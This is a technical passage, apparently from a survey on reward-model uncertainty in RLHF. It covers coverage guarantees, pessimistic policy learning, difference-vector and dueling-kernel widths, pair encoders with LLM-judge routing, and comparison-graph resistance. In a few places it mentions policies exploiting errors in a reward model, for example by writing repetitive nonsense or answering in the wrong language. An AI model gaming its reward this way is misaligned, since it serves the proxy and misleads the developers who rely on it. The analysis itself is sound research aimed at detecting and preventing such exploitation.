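| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 999 | 1.00 | 0.032 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.032 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.032 | 0.045 |

B is worse than C by 1, so it beats C with a probability of about 27%. That one label is the only evidence about the first weight, so if B wins, training makes the weight positive. The fitted reward then ranks A and B above C and D, and a policy that maximizes it chooses A or B and loses at least 1 in true reward. More comparisons of A with B don't help, because the first coordinate cancels in all of them.

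The theorem covers every $n$ above 1, but one step of the written proof assumes more than 500 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues simulated the same problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, running it 100 times at each size. The plain method again did not find a good policy, while the pessimistic method's loss shrank towards zero.

The difference matrix gives A and B a large width that does not shrink as $n$ grows. It gives D a small width, although D never appears in the data, because D differs from C exactly as A differs from B. Single-response widths would not prevent the mistake, because A has both a higher fitted reward and a smaller single-response width than D, so no penalty strength would make D score higher than A. This is the best argument for difference vectors, because single-response widths are misleading here both for the two most familiar responses and for D, which nobody compared.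 The example is artificial, though, since a direction that matters this much would usually appear in more than one comparison in real data.

Theorem 3.10 shows that no method can avoid the coverage term in general. For any method, there is at least one problem whose coverage term, with $v = 0$, is at most $\Lambda$ and on which the method's loss is at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{m/n}$. The proof uses $m/3$ prompts with three responses each. The third response has an embedding of zero, so the embedding of either of the others is also its difference from the third. For each prompt, only a fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ of the comparisons (2% when $\Lambda$ is 10) involve the first response, and only those comparisons show whether it is the best. The lower bound depends on $\Lambda$, $m$ and $n$ in the same way as the guarantee for the pessimistic algorithm.

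### Reward functions of any form

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended these guarantees to rewards that need not be linear in an embedding. For a candidate reward function $r$ and two responses, let

$$e_r(y,y') = \big[r^*(y) - r^*(y')\big] - \big[r(y) - r(y')\big]$$

be the candidate's error in the reward gap. Their coverage coefficient for a policy $\pi$ and a reference distribution $\rho$ is

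$$\sup_r\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\rho}\,[e_r(y,y')]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\,[e_r(y,y')^2]}},$$

or zero if this is negative. The denominator is the typical error on compared pairs, and the numerator is the average error in the policy's advantage over the reference. The coefficient is large if some reward function gets nearly all the compared gaps right but misjudges the policy's advantage. For linear rewards, with the average over the actual pairs in the denominator, it is never larger than Zhu and colleagues' coverage term.

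Their algorithm keeps every reward function that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. It then chooses the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the reference. They explain that the reference is necessary because the set of plausible functions limits errors in reward gaps but "cannot measure the uncertainty of the reward of a single trajectory" (a sequence of decisions, such as a complete response). *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) subtracts a baseline for the same reason.

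If the policy and the reference are the same, the coefficient is zero, because the policy has no advantage over the reference to misestimate. So when the reference is one of the two distributions that supplied the data, the guarantee means the learned policy is no worse than that distribution, even if all the absolute rewards are wrong.

Zhan and colleagues also show that coverage of single responses implies coverage of differences under some conditions. Suppose that the two responses in each pair are drawn independently and that the reference is the distribution of one of them. If the policy produces no response more than $R$ times as often as the other response's distribution does, the coefficient is at most $\sqrt{R}$. This bound does not apply to the four-response example, where the draws are far from independent because A is only ever paired with B. For language models, $R$ can also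 be enormous because so many different responses are possible, while the coefficient on reward gaps can stay small because data about one response is also evidence about similar ones.

Data can cover each step of a response without covering the response as a whole. Zhan and colleagues construct problems in which the policy takes each step at most $c$ times as often as the data, but takes some sequence of $H$ steps $c^H$ times as often. With $c = 2$ and $H = 20$, that is about a million times. They prove that when the data cover only single steps, any method can lose a fixed amount of reward, no matter how many comparisons it has.

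Their algorithm requires finding the policy with the best worst-case performance, which is computationally hard in general. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which is unrelated to AdvPO, gives a method with guarantees on how much data and computation it needs, under a coverage condition on complete trajectories.

### The dueling kernel

Kernels extend the width formula itself to nonlinear rewards. A *kernel* $k(a,a')$ measures the similarity of two responses as the inner product of two feature vectors, which can be infinitely long because the method never writes them out. The inner product of two difference vectors, one for the pair $(a,b)$ and the other for $(a',b')$, expands into four terms:

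$$k_{\text{duel}}\big((a,b),(a',b')\big) = k(a,a') + k(b,b') - k(a,b') - k(b,a').$$

This is the *dueling kernel*, which *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) credits to Pásztor and colleagues (2024). Two pairs are similar under it if their responses differ in similar ways. Putting it into the standard variance formula for kernel regression gives an uncertainty for each pair. If $k$ is the ordinary inner product of embeddings, this variance is exactly $\lambda$ times the squared uncertainty width of the pair's difference vector under the difference matrix.

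The kernel also determines how uncertain the reward difference between two responses is before any data are collected. If every response has a similarity of 1 with itself, the variance of the difference between $a$ and $b$ is $2 - 2k(a,b)$. This is 2 for unrelated responses but only 0.02 for responses with a similarity of 0.99. A learner can therefore be sure that two similar responses have nearly the same reward, even if both are unfamiliar, as long as the kernel measures their similarity accurately.

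Kayal and colleagues use this uncertainty in an algorithm that works in rounds. In each round, it repeatedly compares whichever pair is most uncertain, then discards the options that are unlikely to be best. They prove that, for common kernels, the number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal option is of the same order as the number of direct reward measurements an ordinary bandit learner would need. Losing the absolute reward therefore makes little difference when the goal is to find the best option.

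Some related methods do use a score for each single option. *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Mehta, Neopane and colleagues, 2023) studies how to choose the prompts on which to ask for human feedback. Kayal and colleagues group it with methods based on the *Borda score*, an option's chance of beating a randomly drawn opponent. Under suitable assumptions, a learner can estimate this score much like an ordinary reward, and single-option uncertainty makes sense because all options face the same distribution of opponents. Preference data come close to this design when both responses are sampled independently from one model, which is also when Zhan and colleagues' bound on single responses applies.

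### Staying close to a reference policy

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, add the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$ to the theory. The policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the same penalty term as in AdvPO's objective. Xiong and colleagues prove that pessimism works with a fixed dataset under this objective, and that collecting new comparisons during training helps further.

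The starting model also provides a natural reference for the width. For a linear reward, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, give the uncertainty term in this line of work as

$$\big\|\phi(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0}[\phi(x,y_0)]\big\|_{A^{-1}},$$

where $A$ is a regularized matrix built from the data. The query vector is the difference between a response's embedding and the average embedding of the starting model's responses. A learner that wants to explore adds a multiple of this term to the estimated reward, and a pessimistic one subtracts it.

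Wu and colleagues then question whether the learner needs such a term at all. They study *greedy sampling*, in which the learner fits a reward to the comparisons and uses the policy that is optimal for the fitted reward, with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty. The KL penalty makes this safer than it sounds. For any reward function $r$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

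If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the starting model. With $\beta = 1$, a response that started at 1% probability can reach at most 2.7%, however much the fitted model overestimates its reward. Zhu and colleagues' plain method can put all of its probability on one overrated response.

The proof bounds the policy's loss by a multiple of the squared error in the fitted preferences, which shrinks faster than the error itself. With a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed for a loss of $\varepsilon$ therefore grows like $1/\varepsilon$ instead of the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$. When the learner collects its own comparisons, its total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Earlier work reached both rates under the Bradley-Terry model, but with explicit uncertainty terms.

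The theorem's bound includes a factor that grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. For a fixed dataset, the sufficient number of comparisons is proportional to $(6/\beta)\,e^{2/\beta+1}$. This factor is about 120 for $\beta = 1$ and about 79 billion for $\beta = 0.1$. Greedy sampling may work with far less data, but the theorem is of little practical use when the penalty is weak. The simulations used $\beta = 1$ and six options, with an embedding of 25 numbers under the Bradley-Terry model. Greedy sampling did about as well as methods with an uncertainty bonus, though its regret was slightly higher over time.

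For a fixed dataset, greedy sampling also needs the comparisons to cover the starting model's responses. The theorem's coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between how often the starting model would produce a pair of responses and how often that pair would occur if both sides of the dataset were sampled independently. In the four-response example, the coefficient is infinite if the starting model ever writes D, so the theorem gives no guarantee in a case that Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm handles. The condition is even harder to meet for a language model, because no dataset contains every response the model could write.

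The finding therefore weakens the case for computing a width during training if the KL penalty is strong and the comparisons come from the starting model. It does not support single-response widths. When Wu and colleagues analyse a learner that collects its own comparisons, they still measure uncertainty by how much plausible reward functions disagree about the reward gap between two responses. They also prove similar results for preferences that no reward function can represent, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. There is no reward gap in that case, and they define uncertainty on the prompt and both responses together.

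### Loose constants and changing embeddings

The guarantees contain very large constants. In Lemma 3.1, the constant is large because of $1/\gamma$, which bandit papers call $\kappa$. If rewards lie between −5 and 5, the rewards of two responses can differ by as much as 10, and Kayal and colleagues calculate that this makes $\kappa$ over 22,000. With 170,000 comparisons, as in Anthropic HH, and an embedding of 4,096 numbers, the bound on the loss in Theorem 3.2 would be in the thousands even if $C$ and the coverage term were both 1, although no policy can lose more than 10. Reducing the main part of $f$ to 1 would take about 2 trillion comparisons.

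Part of this comes from the proof technique. The value of $\kappa$ reflects the most lopsided comparison possible, in which the label is nearly certain in advance and so carries almost no information. For two equally good responses, the corresponding number is only 4. Kayal and colleagues remove $\kappa$ from their regret bound by having the learner gradually narrow its comparisons to close competitors. Ben Yahmed and colleagues do something similar for general reward functions, leaving $\kappa$ only in a part of the bound that matters less as the number of rounds grows. Both results require a learner that chooses its own comparisons, so they don't help a developer with a fixed dataset. The constant is also still a factor in the bound of a newer paper, *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026), which measures error with a matrix of difference features for whole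 sequences of decisions.

In practice, the constants multiply every width by the same number, so they do not change which responses look more uncertain, and developers can tune the multiplier, as Zhang and colleagues did for AdvPO. However, the difference matrix distorts the widths by omitting the factor $p(1-p)$. It gives equal weight to pairs with the same difference vector, although a pair that people decide 95% to 5% carries about a fifth as much information as an evenly matched one. Restoring the factor corrects this and takes almost no extra computation.

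The assumption of a fixed embedding is harder to defend, and Zhu and colleagues leave open how to construct valid bounds without it. In an appendix, they allow nonlinear rewards and replace each difference vector with the difference between the two rewards' gradients, which measure how much each reward changes when the weights change slightly. Their bound then contains an error term that remains however much data there is.

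*Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) partly answers this by proving a confidence bound for very wide networks that learn from yes-or-no feedback, using the gradients of the untrained network as features. The bound has an extra error term that grows with the amount of data and shrinks only as the inverse sixth root of the network's width. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the network would have to be about 256 times as wide each time the data doubled to keep this term constant. AdvPO's theorem also relies on very wide networks, so this weakness is not a reason to prefer single-response measures.

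The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between two rewards, whatever the network, so comparisons provide evidence about gaps even while the embedding changes. The policy that writes repetitive nonsense is still a harder case for difference vectors, because the theorems assume that the true reward is linear in the embedding, or at least belongs to the set of functions considered. If that assumption fails for such text, a small width for the gap between two nonsense responses is misleading.

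## Encoding the prompt with the response, or both responses together

The single-response matrix and the difference matrix both depend on embeddings, so neither can reflect information the embeddings leave out. A network can encode the response alone, the prompt followed by one response, or the prompt followed by both. Ordinary reward models encode the prompt and one response, which gives the embedding $\phi(x,y)$ in the formulas so far. A *pair encoder* takes the prompt and both responses together as input and outputs a preference.

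A trained reward model can come close to encoding the response alone, though developers rarely intend this. The experiments in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) removed parts of the input to reward models that score worked solutions. Deleting the question generally changed the reward less than other cuts, perhaps partly because a worked solution repeats much of the question. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) proposes a remedy that separates the prompt's intention from features of the response that do not depend on context. Training then favors responses that match the intention.

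### What the prompt adds

Two toy feature maps show when the prompt affects coverage. In the first, the embedding is the sum of a prompt part and a response part, $\phi(x,y) = a(x) + b(y)$. The prompt part cancels in every difference vector:

$$\phi(x,y^+) - \phi(x,y^-) = b(y^+) - b(y^-).$$

A comparison on one prompt is then evidence about every prompt, but such a model ranks answers poorly. If it scores "Paris" above "Rome" when a user asks for the capital of France, it must also do so when the user asks for the capital of Italy.

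*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning about many people's preferences from a few comparisons, assumes that for any direction in embedding space, some prompt has two possible responses that differ along exactly that direction. The sum breaks this assumption because two responses to the same prompt can't differ along a direction that only $a(x)$ uses.

In the second map, the embedding contains every product of a prompt feature and a response feature, written $\phi(x,y) = a(x)\otimes b(y)$. The difference vector is

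$$a(x)\otimes\big[b(y^+) - b(y^-)\big],$$

which still depends on the prompt. Suppose the only response feature is length, and the prompt features are $(1,0)$ for a maths question and $(0,1)$ for a poem request. If the chosen response is one unit longer, the difference vector is $(1,0)$ on a maths question and $(0,1)$ on a poem request. After 100 such maths pairs, with $\lambda = 0.01$, one extra unit of length has an uncertainty width of 0.1 on maths questions and 10 on poem requests. People's liking for longer maths answers is no evidence that they like longer poems. Partial overlap between prompts helps surprisingly little. A request for a poem about geometry, with features $(0.6, 0.8)$, still has a width of 8. Under the sum, the width would be 0.1 for all three prompts.

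A reward model needs something like the products to detect whether an answer fits its question, so good coverage of one kind of prompt may not carry over to another.

### A French answer to an English prompt

A constructed example shows how the encodings can disagree. In half of the preference pairs, the prompt and both responses are in English, and in the other half they are all in French. During training, the policy starts to answer English prompts in French. The table shows the uncertainty each method would give for two answers to an English prompt.

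| What the method scores | One French answer, one English | Two French answers |
|---|---|---|
| Each response alone | Low for both | Low for both |
| The prompt with each response | High for the French answer | High for both |
| The difference, sum features | High | Low |
| The difference, product features | High | High |
| The prompt with both responses | High | High |

The first two rows use a single-response matrix. Scoring the response alone misses the problem, because half of the training responses are in French. Adding the prompt reveals it, because no training example pairs an English prompt with a French response. This works even with sum features, if the prompt's language and the response's language have separate coordinates.

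The difference between a French and an English answer lies partly along a language direction that cancels in every training pair. Uncertainty should be high here, because the data don't show how much people mind an answer in the wrong language. When both answers are in French, the language direction cancels again, and with sum features the French training pairs cover the remaining difference. The model may well rank the two answers correctly, but the uncertainty measure doesn't detect that both are in the wrong language. This is a weakness of comparing a policy's responses only with each other. Comparing them with a reference response from the starting model, which still answers in English, would make the uncertainty high again.

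The pair encoder gives high uncertainty in both cases, because no training input mixes languages. This is a good argument for joint encoding, but it assumes that the encoder's output encodes the mismatch. The languages always matched in training, so encoding a mismatch never helped to predict a preference. The output would contain that information only because of what the network learned in pretraining.

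### Whether uncertainty about a single reward makes sense

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a pair encoder that estimates its own uncertainty. Only when the estimated uncertainty is high do they consult an *LLM judge*, a language model that reasons in writing before it picks the better response. The judge is more accurate than the pair encoder but much slower.

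They chose a pair encoder because they consider uncertainty ill-posed for a *pointwise* reward model, which scores each response separately. Because of the prompt offset, even infinite data cannot determine which reward function training returns. This makes it hard to choose the prior distribution over rewards that a Bayesian uncertainty estimate requires. It also makes ensembles hard to interpret, since high variance could mean real uncertainty or just different offsets. A pair encoder directly estimates the reward gap, which the comparisons determine wherever there are data.

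The argument is right about absolute rewards. But one can remove the variance from offsets without a pair encoder, by measuring how much the difference between the two responses' rewards varies across the ensemble.

A prior over single rewards isn't an obstacle either. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) uses a Gaussian process as the prior for the reward of a single item and derives the distribution this implies for the gap between two items. The covariance of these gaps is the four-term formula of the dueling kernel, in which an offset shared by all responses to a prompt cancels. If the prior includes a random offset for each prompt, with variance $v$, the similarity of any two responses to the same prompt increases by $v$. For two pairs on one prompt, the four terms change by $v + v - v - v = 0$, and for pairs on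 different prompts no term changes. The uncertainty about gaps therefore doesn't depend on $v$.

Xu and colleagues' objection does apply to methods that combine two single-response uncertainties. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods, gives each response a reward interval and calculates the largest plausible gap as the top of one interval minus the bottom of the other. In the earlier example with embeddings $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, each response has a width of 10 under the difference matrix, while their difference has a width of 0.1. Combining the two intervals would give the gap a margin of error of 20, which is 200 times too wide. RewardUQ's ensemble reduces this problem with a training penalty on $\big[r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big]^2$, which pushes the average of the two rewards in each pair toward zero and so limits how much the ensemble members' offsets can differ.

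So the offset is a good reason to measure uncertainty about gaps, but difference vectors also do this. The argument for joint encoding therefore has to be based on what a network can learn by reading two responses together. For instance, it could find the one line where two programs differ, even if their separate embeddings are nearly identical.

### The Gaussian-process layer

Xu and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. The network reads the prompt and both responses as one sequence, and its final hidden state at the last token is the joint encoding $h$, a vector of 4,096 numbers. A fixed random layer turns $h$ into another 4,096 numbers,

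$$z(h) = \sqrt{2/4096}\;\cos(Wh + \eta),$$

where training leaves the random weights $W$ and random phases $\eta$ unchanged. A trained linear layer then turns $z$ into a raw reward gap $g$. These cosine features approximate a Gaussian process. The inner product of two feature vectors is close to 1 when the encodings are close together and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

The uncertainty comes from a matrix built over the training pairs:

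$$A = 0.001\,I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^\top, \qquad u = \sqrt{1 + 10\,z^\top A^{-1} z}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted chance of the preference in pair $i$. The term $z^\top A^{-1}z$ is a squared uncertainty width, where the query vector $z$ is the joint features of a pair. The matrix $A$ includes the factor $p(1-p)$, which the difference matrix leaves out. The model's final estimate of the gap is $g/u$, so uncertainty moves predictions towards a tie. A raw gap of 2 gives an 88% preference when $u$ is 1, but 81% when $u$ is 1.4.

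This design, called SNGP (spectral-normalized Gaussian process), also limits how far a network layer can stretch the distances between its inputs, to make distance in the encoding reflect how unfamiliar a pair is. Xu and colleagues apply the limit only to the linear layer in the last transformer block, so earlier layers can still discard differences between inputs.

A network that reads one response after the other can learn to favor the response in a particular position. To prevent this, the training data include every pair in both orders, with the label flipped in the second copy. The published loss formula is probably a misprint, because it gives both copies the same value, which would teach the model nothing about the second order. After training, the method runs the network on both orders, averages the two uncertainties, and takes half the difference between the two predicted gaps.

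### Results against random routing

Xu and colleagues trained on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference, a set of human comparisons. After two passes over the data, they froze the weights and made a third pass to compute $A$. The extra layer lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with an ordinary pair encoder.

They tested the uncertainty on RewardBench, with 2,985 pairs, and RM-Bench, with 11,943 comparisons designed to mislead models through style. A router sent the pairs with the highest $u$ to the judge, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. As a control, they sent the judge the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table gives overall accuracy in percent.

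| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| | 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| | 100% | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| | 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| | 100% | 88.1 | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, uncertainty routing got 86% of the improvement from sending every pair to the judge, with 42.5% of the calls. The judge took longer on the uncertain pairs, but uncertainty routing still did better than random routing at equal running time. It scored 90.6% in 540 seconds, while random routing scored 89.1% in 541.

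The estimate clearly finds pairs that the judge can correct, but it is less clear what it has learned to recognize. On RM-Bench, replacing the pair encoder with the judge raised accuracy by 36 points in maths and 34 in code, but by less than 1 in safety. A router that only recognized maths and code prompts would also beat random routing, and Xu and colleagues did not test one. On the safety part of RewardBench, random routing beat uncertainty routing at the largest budget, 91.6% to 90.0%. Xu and colleagues also did not compare $u$ with the width of a difference vector or of a single response, so the experiment doesn't show that joint encoding is the better measure.

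The downstream results are weaker. Xu and colleagues trained policies on 19,456 prompts with RLOO, which can use the pair encoder's outputs directly because it scores each response by its average reward gap over the others in its group. They converted the judge's verdicts to reward gaps of 2, 0 or −2. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the starting model won 24.5% of comparisons with a fixed opponent, and training without the judge raised this to 28.1%. Sending about 18% of comparisons to the judge gave 29.8% with uncertainty routing and 28.5% with random routing, but the confidence intervals extend about 2 points either side, so this difference could be chance. Random routing of 6.4% of comparisons gave 26.5%, lower than with no judge, which suggests that the scores are noisy. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another test of general instructions, uncertainty routing beat random routing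 by about half a point or less in raw win rate at every budget.

### What joint encoding costs

A pointwise reward model encodes each of the $K$ responses in a group once, while Xu and colleagues' pair encoder encodes all $K(K-1)$ ordered pairs. That takes 12 forward passes instead of 4 for their group size of 4, and would take 240 instead of 16 for 16 responses. Each input is also longer because it contains two responses. If the prompt and every response have the same length, the pair encoder processes 4.5 times as many tokens for 4 responses and 22.5 times as many for 16. In a batch of 256 prompts, up to 276 of the 1,536 distinct comparisons went to the judge. Difference vectors give an uncertainty for every pair from only $K$ forward passes, because subtracting embeddings takes almost no computation.

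One compromise is to use the pair encoder to evaluate policies but not to train them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chat system in commercial use, describes a pointwise and a pairwise model, both built from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The developers train the policy on the pointwise scores and use both models to compare finished policies. A policy that has exploited an error in the pointwise model then also has to do well in the pairwise model's comparisons, which are computed differently.

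A pair encoder also has to learn to reverse its preference when the two responses swap places, whereas subtracting separate scores guarantees this. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that the outputs of pair encoders stay highly asymmetric even when developers shuffle the order of responses in training. Their alternative gives each response its own vector and is exactly symmetric. With two coordinates per response, the score of response $i$ over response $j$ is $v_{i1}v_{j2} - v_{i2}v_{j1}$, which changes sign when the two swap places. If the second coordinate is the same constant for every response, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Three vectors at 120 degrees to each other produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. On test data with such cycles, the method was 100% accurate, while Bradley-Terry models were between 50% and 63% accurate.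 The method needs only $K$ readings, and *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for policy training. But it gives a score without an uncertainty, so the coverage question remains open.

Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, used a small simulation to measure how much accuracy a model loses when it has to learn symmetry from data. A simulated person compared 130 pairs of indoor temperature and humidity settings. A Gaussian process with the dueling kernel predicted 95% of new comparisons correctly. A standard Gaussian-process classifier and a small neural network, both trained on every pair in both orders, reached 86% and 85%. When two training comparisons implied a third by transitivity, the dueling kernel always predicted it correctly, while the other two models got about 6% of such cases wrong.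 The simulated person had a consistent reward function, which favored the dueling kernel, and a large language model may learn symmetry better than a small network.

Order effects can also signal uncertainty. *SCOPE* (2026) has a language model judge each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities. If the model gives a response a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and a 10% chance when it comes second, the average is 50% and the uncertainty score reaches its maximum. Xu and colleagues' $u$ doesn't account for this disagreement between orders. If their encoder always favored the first response, the two predicted gaps would cancel to zero, but the router would still accept the result as long as both orders resembled the training data.

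The last problem is that $u$ measures how unfamiliar the whole input is. Suppose a policy writes two identical poems in Welsh, a language missing from the training data. Their reward gap is zero, and averaging the prediction over both orders gives exactly zero. Their joint encoding could still be far from every training pair, and the router would then send them to the judge unnecessarily. The joint encoding of two poems that differed only in a spelling mistake could also be far from every training pair, even though their difference vector might be familiar from thousands of English pairs. Whether a high $u$ is excessive in that case depends on whether people mind spelling mistakes in Welsh poems as much as in English text, which is the question of sums and products again.

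A pair kernel from *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (2020) avoids the worst of this. It defines the similarity of the pairs $(a,b)$ and $(a',b')$ as

$$k(a,a')\,k(b,b') - k(a,b')\,k(b,a').$$

If every response has a similarity of 1 with itself, the prior variance of a pair's score is $1 - k(a,b)^2$. This is zero for identical responses and about 0.02 for responses with a similarity of 0.99, however unfamiliar they are. But the kernel multiplies similarities, so a training pair is evidence about a new pair only if both of its responses resemble the new ones. The score for two substantially different Welsh poems would remain uncertain even if the data contained many English pairs that differ in the same way. The kernel also allows cyclic preferences. Benavoli and Azzimonti advise against allowing them by default, because apparent cycles often come from noise or several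 competing standards, and modelling those causes is more accurate than giving up a consistent reward.

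## Which directions the preference pairs pin down

For a fixed embedding, linear algebra settles which parts of the reward head the comparisons determine. Two heads fit the data equally well if they predict the same reward gap for every pair. Suppose a vector $u$ is at right angles to every difference vector, so that $u^\top d_i = 0$ for every pair $i$. Then for any number $t$,

$$(w + t\,u)^\top d_i = w^\top d_i,$$

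so adding a multiple of $u$ to the head changes no prediction about the data. Such a $u$ is an *undetermined direction*. If it has length one, its uncertainty width under the difference matrix is $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, and more pairs of the same kind never reduce it.

The comparisons determine the reward gap between two responses exactly when the difference between their embeddings is a weighted sum of difference vectors in the data. This is why, in the earlier four-response example, the comparisons of A with B determine the gap between D and C even though nobody compared D.

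With an embedding of 4,096 numbers, 600 pairs leave at least 3,496 directions undetermined. The 170,000 pairs in Anthropic HH may leave none, but nearly undetermined directions cause almost the same trouble. Suppose the difference vectors typically have a component of 1 along one direction and 0.001 along another. After 170,000 pairs, with $\lambda = 0.01$, the width is about 0.0024 along the first direction and 2.4 along the second.

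If there are no undetermined directions, enough data would fix the whole head, and therefore the absolute reward of every response. This is consistent with the earlier result that comparisons can't detect a prompt offset, because a linear head can't represent most offsets. It can add $c(x)$ to the rewards only if some direction $u$ satisfies $u^\top\phi(x,y) = c(x)$ for every response to every prompt, and any such $u$ is undetermined. When no such direction exists, the assumption of linearity fixes the absolute rewards, so they are only as reliable as that assumption.

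### Comparison graphs

The simplest case gives every response its own reward and shares nothing between responses. The embedding of a response is then a list of zeros with a single 1 in that response's position, and the head is just the list of rewards. Zhu and colleagues point out that the difference matrix, without the multiple of the identity, becomes a *graph Laplacian*. The graph has a point for each response and a line for each pair that people compared. Suppose people compare A with B, B with C, and D with E, ten times each. The matrix is

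$$\begin{pmatrix} 10 & -10 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ -10 & 20 & -10 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & -10 & 10 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 10 & -10\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -10 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each diagonal entry counts how often a response appears, and each other entry is minus the number of comparisons between two responses. The vectors $(1,1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,0,1,1)$ are undetermined directions, because adding the same amount to A, B and C, or to D and E, doesn't change the gap between any two responses that were compared. The data therefore determine the gap between A and C, although nobody compared them directly, but not the gap between A and D. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the width is about 0.45 for the gap between A and C and about 9 for the gap between A and D.

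Each connected part of the graph has one undetermined direction, and rewards are comparable only within a part. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) assumes a connected graph for this reason. Even in a connected graph, the all-ones direction remains undetermined, so Zhu and colleagues require the rewards to sum to zero.

Within a connected part, if each comparison is treated as a one-ohm resistor and $\lambda$ is negligible, the squared width of a gap is the *effective resistance* between the two responses, which is the resistance a meter would measure between those two points of the network. Ten comparisons of A with B act as ten resistors in parallel, with a resistance of 0.1 ohms. With ten comparisons of B with C as well, the path from A through B to C has a resistance of 0.2 ohms. Adding ten direct comparisons of A with C would lower the resistance between A and C to about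 0.07 ohms.

Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, show that this resistance governs the error of fitted rewards. With $n$ responses whose true rewards lie in a bounded range, and a well enough connected graph, the error in every gap is with high probability at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{R \log n} + \frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda_2}.$$

Here $R$ is the effective resistance between the two responses, and $\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. This eigenvalue is zero for a disconnected graph and grows as the graph becomes harder to cut in two. Earlier bounds required the comparisons to be spread fairly evenly or to meet conditions that are hard to check. This bound allows some responses to appear far more often than others.

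The choice of pairs matters as well as their number, and *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) uses the Laplacian to derive guidelines for choosing them. If people make 900 comparisons among ten responses and compare only neighbours in a chain, 100 times each, the resistance between the two ends is 0.09. If they instead compare one response with each of the other nine, 100 times each, the resistance between any two of those nine is 0.02. If they spread the comparisons evenly over all 45 pairs, the resistance between any two responses is 0.01.

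In preference data for language models, however, most responses appear in only one comparison, so the graph splits into isolated pairs. Rankings like InstructGPT's link more responses. If someone ranks nine responses to a prompt, all 36 pairs are linked and the resistance between any two responses is 2/9, compared with 1 for a single pair. The real gain is smaller because comparisons taken from one person's ranking are not independent. In either case, no line joins responses to different prompts, so the comparisons leave each prompt's offset undetermined. Only the embedding connects comparisons for different prompts.

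### Variation within and between prompts

How the pairs are sampled determines which directions the difference matrix covers. Suppose both responses to a prompt $x$ come independently from the same distribution, as when a developer samples one model twice. Let $\mu_x$ be the mean embedding of responses to that prompt and $\Sigma_x$ their covariance. The two embeddings are $\mu_x + e_1$ and $\mu_x + e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent with mean zero. The mean cancels in the difference vector, which is $e_1 - e_2$ or its negative, depending on which response won. The sign doesn't affect the product $dd^\top$, so

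$$\mathbb{E}[dd^\top \mid x] = \mathbb{E}[e_1e_1^\top] + \mathbb{E}[e_2e_2^\top] - \mathbb{E}[e_1e_2^\top] - \mathbb{E}[e_2e_1^\top] = 2\Sigma_x.$$

The last two expectations are zero because the draws are independent. Averaging over prompts gives $2\Sigma_{\text{within}}$, twice the average covariance within a prompt.

A single embedding keeps its mean. Its expected contribution to the single-response matrix is $\Sigma_x + \mu_x\mu_x^\top$. Let $m$ be the average of $\mu_x$ over all prompts, and let $\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ be the covariance of $\mu_x$ from prompt to prompt. Each pair adds two embeddings, so its expected contribution is

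$$2\,\Sigma_{\text{within}} + 2\,\Sigma_{\text{between}} + 2\,mm^\top.$$

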